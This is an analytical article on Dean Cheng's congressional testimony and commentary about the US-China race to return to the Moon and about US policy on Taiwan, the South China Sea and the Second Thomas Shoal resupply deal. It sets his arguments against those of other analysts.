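Cheng testified that China has an advantage because it "sticks to a plan", according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Getting Back to the Moon Before China No Sure Bet* (2025). He attributed this to authoritarian rule, in which the bureaucracy carries out the leader's orders. He compared the contest to "a relay of marathons", in which a country can run the fastest second or third leg and still lose. He wanted the United States to aim for a lasting presence on the Moon, since the country that stays will set the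 standards for later operations there.

Clayton Swope of the Center for Strategic and International Studies thought the American market system was better because it gives new ideas a chance. He supported this view with figures in his written statement, *Strategic Trajectories* (Swope, 2025). By late November 2025, the United States had made more than 160 successful launches that year and put over 2,000 payloads into orbit, compared with nearly 80 launches and about 250 payloads for China. Guowang, a planned Chinese network of 13,000 internet satellites, had fewer than 150 in orbit, while SpaceX's Starlink had over 8,000 operating.

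These numbers are a serious objection to the idea that central planning alone wins. But most of the American payloads were Starlink satellites, and a company that makes money selling internet service has no similar reason to put people on the Moon. Swope himself asked for "stable government spending and program direction" to fund science and exploration that have no strong commercial case, and Cheng agrees with him on this.

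Michael Griffin, who ran NASA under George W. Bush, objected to the plan itself. NASA's Artemis program relies on lunar landers from SpaceX and Blue Origin that must refuel in space with extremely cold propellants, which continuously boil away. Nobody had yet demonstrated such refueling, and Griffin saw no way to do it with current technology. He said NASA should "only stick to a plan if it makes sense" and wanted it to start again. His objection reveals a weakness in Cheng's argument, because a government that cannot easily change course will also persist with a bad design. However, starting again also has drawbacks, which NASA has experienced several times since Apollo.

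### Who will reach the Moon next

Cheng's view of the lunar race changed as China's plans did. In 2014 he told the Senate that there was no official sign of a crewed Chinese landing. Ten years later he told The Wire China that the Chinese were likely to land before the Americans could return. He thought some countries might then leave the American-led Artemis partnership for China's planned lunar research station, or join both. He also thought China might get the best site for water and set the standard for lunar timekeeping. In December 2025 a member of the House subcommittee asked whether NASA was on track to arrive first, and Cheng replied, "no, I am very pessimistic." Swope said he was "worried", Besha said "maybe" and Griffin said there was "no possible way" under the present plan.

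On paper, the United States is now ahead of China. Artemis II flew around the Moon in April 2026. NASA has changed Artemis III, originally the landing mission, into a two-week docking test in Earth orbit next summer. Artemis IV is scheduled to land in 2028, according to Newsweek's *NASA Chief Warns China Is Closing Gap in 'New Space Race'* (2026), while China's target is still "before 2030". NASA says its changes improve the chances of a landing in 2028. CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026) reported that the agency will choose between the SpaceX and Blue Origin landers only after testing.

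Both countries are late with the robotic missions that come first. China called off the launch of Chang'e-7, a lander bound for the lunar south pole, hours before liftoff in August and has postponed it until at least 2027. Foust (2026) wrote in *Dodging bullets and firing blanks* that none of the four American robotic landers NASA had hoped would launch in 2026 had flown by late October. Foust also quoted NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, as saying that Chang'e-7 could have denied others access to "some of the most interesting spots" near the pole. Cheng had raised the same concern about access to water two years earlier.

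Cheng's pessimism is still reasonable, though the outcome is far from settled. Since 2019 the American target has slipped from 2024 to 2028, and if it slips another two years, China could land first even if it only just meets its own deadline. But China has less room for delay than his remarks imply. If its crewed program runs as late as its lunar sample return and space station did, it will not land until the early 2030s.

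## Policy advice on Taiwan, the South China Sea and relations with Beijing

Cheng's advice on China's territorial claims is mostly hawkish, although on Taiwan it is more cautious than the titles of his short commentaries suggest.

### Taiwan

Heritage published Cheng's fullest statement on Taiwan, *Why Taiwan Matters to Beijing* (Cheng, 2022), on September 23, seven weeks after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taipei and the large Chinese exercises that followed. The paper gives three reasons why China will not drop its claim to the island.

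The first is political. The Communist Party cannot point to elections to justify its rule, so it claims credit for ending the "Century of Humiliation", when foreign powers took Chinese territory. China ceded Taiwan to Japan in 1895, and the losing side in the Chinese civil war retreated there in 1949, so the Party says the country is still not whole. A leader who "lost" Taiwan would face political consequences at home. Xi Jinping would be especially exposed because he has gathered so much power that he has nobody to share the blame with.

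The second reason is geographic. Under Mao, China built its arms plants deep inland, but since the 1980s its wealth has grown along the coast, and it now imports food and energy by sea. Its ships have to pass the "first island chain", which runs from Japan through Taiwan and the Philippines and consists largely of American allies and friends. Chinese forces could operate in Taiwan's waters if the island were compliant, and if China owned it outright, it could put radars and air-defense missiles there to shield the coast.

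Cheng's third reason is economic. According to figures he cites, Taiwanese firms make over 60 percent of the world's chips and over 90 percent of the most advanced ones. He thinks Beijing would like to take the factories intact and use them to put pressure on other countries. This is the weakest of the three reasons, because the factories depend on foreign machines, materials and software that would probably stop arriving after an invasion, and because China claimed Taiwan long before the island made chips.

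Cheng expected Beijing to press its claim to Taiwan more firmly over the next quarter-century, but he did not predict an early attack. He wrote that the war in Ukraine had shown how hard a large offensive is even across a land border, and that a landing from the sea would be harder.

Cheng recommended that the United States arm Taiwan, share intelligence and plan jointly with its military. He also advised Washington to strengthen US forces in the region, help Taiwan take part in bodies such as the World Health Organization and Interpol, and keep its policy of "strategic ambiguity", under which it declines to say whether it would fight for the island.

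He also objected to American officials deciding which weapons Taiwan could buy. The Biden administration favored "asymmetric" arms, such as portable missiles, and had reportedly refused to sell Taiwan early-warning aircraft and anti-submarine helicopters. Cheng pointed out that Ukraine was asking for tanks, artillery and fighter jets as well as portable missiles. But he does not answer the usual argument for asymmetric arms, which is that Chinese missiles could destroy large aircraft and their runways at the start of a war.

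One of Cheng's recommendations also conflicts with his own analysis. He writes that a Chinese leader could suffer politically even from "smaller 'losses'", such as Taiwan gaining a meaningful part in international organizations, but he advises Washington to seek that role for Taiwan. The policy may still be worth the risk, since isolation makes Taiwan easier to coerce, but Cheng does not weigh that benefit against the risk in the paper.

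### "One China" and strategic ambiguity

Under its "one China" policy, the United States recognizes Beijing as China's only government and acknowledges, without endorsing, its claim to Taiwan. Donald Trump questioned the policy in December 2016, shortly after taking a phone call from Taiwan's president. On January 26, 2017, the website War on the Rocks published *Isn't One China Enough?* (Jackson, Rapp-Hooper and Cheng, 2017), an episode of the podcast *Pacific Pundit* about the policy. The host, Van Jackson, interviewed Cheng and Mira Rapp-Hooper of the Center for a New American Security. According to the episode's summary, both offered advice on relations between China and Taiwan, but the summary doesn't describe either one's position.

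Cheng's own position is clearer elsewhere. He wrote in his 2022 paper that Taiwan should seek more autonomy without officially renouncing the one-China concept. At a House hearing a month after the podcast, he complained that the United States had invited China to RIMPAC, a large naval exercise in the Pacific, while excluding Taiwan. China had sent an uninvited spy ship to the exercise in 2014. Cheng seems to have wanted to keep the policy's wording but treat Taiwan more generously in practice. The Pentagon withdrew China's invitation to the 2018 exercise, though over the South China Sea rather than Taiwan.

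Analysts disagree more openly about strategic ambiguity. In a March brief, Brookings (2026) argued that Washington should re-examine the policy, which dates from a time when relations with China were improving. The Quincy Institute's *Beyond Strategic Ambiguity* recommends keeping the policy for some years while Washington prepares, then replacing it with a clear statement that American forces will not intervene directly. Cheng favors keeping the policy because Taiwan's leaders answer to their own voters, and a promise of unconditional support might mislead them.

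### Island building in the South China Sea

China claims most of the South China Sea with a "nine-dash line" on its maps, and from about 2013 it dredged sand onto reefs there to make artificial islands. In March 2015 War on the Rocks published *China's Menacing Sandcastles in the South China Sea*, a collection of seven short pieces (Erickson, Strange and colleagues, 2015). Cheng wrote one, and Andrew Erickson and Austin Strange co-wrote another.

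In his piece, Cheng explained how Beijing probably saw the dispute. Vietnam and others had built on their reefs first, China had important bases nearby on Hainan Island, and Chinese leaders suspected the other claimants of acting for the United States. These leaders also called the sea "blue soil", so Cheng expected them to claim the water as well as the islands. He gave the United States no advice, but most of the other contributors did. Rapp-Hooper wanted Washington to give an international tribunal evidence of what the reefs had looked like before the dredging, and Zack Cooper wanted it to accept more risk.

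In July 2016, the tribunal hearing the Philippines' case against China ruled that the nine-dash line gave China no historic right to the South China Sea's resources. Cheng testified that September at the House Foreign Affairs Committee's hearing *Diplomacy and Security in the South China Sea* (2016) and described the growth of China's navy and air force. He gave his most detailed advice on February 28, 2017, in *China's "Core" Maritime Interests* (Cheng, 2017), his written testimony to the committee's Asia subcommittee.

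Much of that advice was economic. Cheng wanted the United States, Europe and Japan to shut out the Chinese companies that built the islands. One of them, CCCC Dredging, wanted to work worldwide, and would then have to choose between that business and the South China Sea. He also suggested that Washington bar such companies from American stock exchanges and help China's neighbors explore for oil. He wanted Washington to treat the ruling as the basis of international law and to study sending Coast Guard cutters, which he thought would signal its position without seeming to escalate.

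The cutters are a doubtful idea, because Beijing might well find an American law-enforcement ship in these waters as provocative as a destroyer. Cheng explained in the same testimony that China uses coast guard ships because they imply that the waters are its own to police.

Later U.S. policy came closer to his economic proposals. In 2020 the State Department endorsed the main findings of the ruling, and the Commerce Department restricted exports to 24 Chinese companies involved in the island building, including CCCC's dredging group. The restrictions were narrower than the ban Cheng had proposed and came after China had finished most of the work. Nothing indicates that his testimony influenced either decision.

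At the hearing, recorded in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Checking China's Maritime Push* (2017), Brad Sherman, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, asked why the islands mattered so much. He said that almost all the trade passing them was going to or from Chinese ports, and that tankers bound for Japan could take another route for a fraction of a cent per gallon. Cheng had partly anticipated this in his written testimony, where he compared container ships to railways, which run to a timetable and cannot simply add a day. But a day's delay would add expense without cutting off trade, so it doesn't justify calling the sea the "carotid artery" of world trade. His case is stronger when it rests on the precedent of letting a large country take over waters that others have a legal right to use.

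### The Second Thomas Shoal deal

In 1999 the Philippines deliberately grounded an old landing ship, the *Sierra Madre*, on Second Thomas Shoal, and it has kept marines aboard ever since. Chinese vessels tried to block their supplies, and a Filipino sailor lost a finger in a clash on June 17, 2024. A month later Manila and Beijing announced a deal to let supplies through, but they immediately disagreed over whether Manila had promised to give notice of each trip and allow inspections.

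Cheng was by then at the U.S. Institute of Peace (USIP), which published *China, Philippines Have Big Disagreements Over Their Recent Deal*, a set of expert answers, on July 25. Two of his colleagues thought the deal gave both countries "much-needed breathing room", and another said Manila would see it as a win. Cheng answered only the last question, on how Washington should respond.

Cheng warned Americans not to be "mesmerized" by an agreement when China had given up none of its claims. The 1951 US defense treaty with the Philippines covers attacks on Philippine public vessels, and Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security advisor, had said this included the grounded ship. Cheng called Sullivan's warning to Beijing a good first step, but an empty one without the forces to support it. He wrote that deterrence there "requires a willingness to risk conflict, in order to maintain the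 peace." He wanted enough force to guarantee the garrison's supplies and neutralize Chinese interference, so that Beijing would have to decide whether to escalate.

The first supply trip under the deal succeeded two days later. In *Rejecting Xi's bullying at the Second Thomas Shoal*, Tkacik counted nine Chinese ships around it, three of them warships. Schultheiss (2024) studied the trip in *Can China and the Philippines Save Their South China Sea Understanding?* and concluded that the arrangement could respect both sides' red lines. Cheng was right that the deal settled nothing about ownership, but he underestimated it as a way to feed the marines without a fight. American warnings may have helped persuade Beijing to negotiate, which would support his broader point about the alliance.

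### From Heritage to the Institute of Peace

Cheng's tone toward the Biden administration softened. The Heritage Foundation's list of his 2021 commentaries includes "Sherman's China Visit Was a Quiet Disaster", about a trip by Deputy Secretary of State Wendy Sherman, and another title calls that November's Xi-Biden summit "unproductive". When Sullivan went to Beijing in 2024, Cheng told a radio interviewer that the purpose was probably "simply to have communications", according to the U.S. Institute of Peace. Editors often write headlines, so the titles may exaggerate the change in tone. Some of his Heritage work had little to do with party politics. In October 2021 he testified to a House subcommittee about the Marshall Islands, their history as an American nuclear test site and their value to US defense, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Heritage Experts Testify Before Congress on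 Issues at Home and Abroad* (2021).

His judgments about China barely changed. In an undated radio interview from his time at USIP, he explained China's use of coast guard ships much as he had in 2017, again comparing the largest to World War II cruisers. He also still criticized a Democratic administration, saying that between 2012 and 2015 the Navy had stopped sailing through the disputed waters to challenge China's claims, and that "we are still digging ourselves out of that hole." His 2024 advice on the use of force was firmer than the dredging bans and cutters he had recommended to Congress, though by then China was obstructing supplies to an ally's troops.

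The kind of publication seems to have affected Cheng's tone as much as his employer did. Six days after the measured Taiwan paper, Heritage released *Responding to the China Challenge: Blueprint 2.0* (Cheng and Carafano, 2022), an update of *Assessing Beijing's Power* (Cheng, Lohman and colleagues, 2020). The new report rejects "managing competition" as a goal and quotes Ronald Reagan's summary of his Soviet strategy, "We win and they lose," whereas the Taiwan paper had said that peaceful management of the strait mattered more than ever. Two years later the Institute of Peace listed Cheng among the contributors to an article with "Managing Competition" in its title, about Sullivan's trip.

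In a January 2025 USIP interview, *Dean Cheng on China's Geopolitical Vision and Implications for the U.S.*, Cheng said the United States had too few people who could read Chinese. He also said it had no consensus on matters such as TikTok or investment, and could not keep to a strategy without one. He advised the incoming Trump administration to work against China's overall plan instead of reacting to individual incidents. The interview also promoted his book on Chinese lunar exploration, *China and the New Moon Race*.

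### The risk of provoking Beijing

Michael Swaine, then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, made the main objection to this kind of advice at the 2017 hearing. He told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that a continuous American military build-up would "more likely make the situation much worse." He argued that the disputed waters are close to China, that nationalism makes it hard for either side to back down in public, and that the United States could not expect to stay dominant there as China grew. He wanted Washington to lead talks on mutual restraint and a binding code of conduct. In *Defending Without Provoking*, Shidore (2025) makes a similar argument about the Philippines and recommends keeping the alliance commitment while avoiding a military confrontation.

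Michael Auslin of the American Enterprise Institute argued at the same hearing that China would keep testing its neighbors if belligerent acts brought no response. Cheng did not reply to Swaine directly, but called for a "comprehensive approach" that included trade and finance. The title of one of his August 2022 commentaries on the Heritage Foundation's list describes the Chinese exercises after Pelosi's visit as "largely pre-planned". This bears on the objection because it suggests that Beijing had wanted to hold them anyway, though a military can prepare an exercise in advance and still need an occasion to hold it.

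In a brief on Taiwan, Swaine (2025) has since acknowledged the opposite danger, warning that cutting back American commitments could make allies lose confidence in Washington and lead Beijing to take destabilizing actions. He recommended extensive consultations to prevent this.

Cheng accepts part of the objection on Taiwan. He wants to keep strategic ambiguity because the Party would see foreign support for independence as a threat to its hold on power. But at Second Thomas Shoal, he assumes that Beijing will reconsider when it meets force. The defense treaty is a good reason to treat the Philippines differently, since breaking a formal promise would worry every other ally, but it does not explain why China would be more willing to back down there. In 2017, Cheng told Congress that Chinese leaders increasingly viewed the South China Sea, like Taiwan and Tibet, as something they could not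 lose without inviting further losses. If he was right, using force to get supplies through is more dangerous than his 2024 advice allows.
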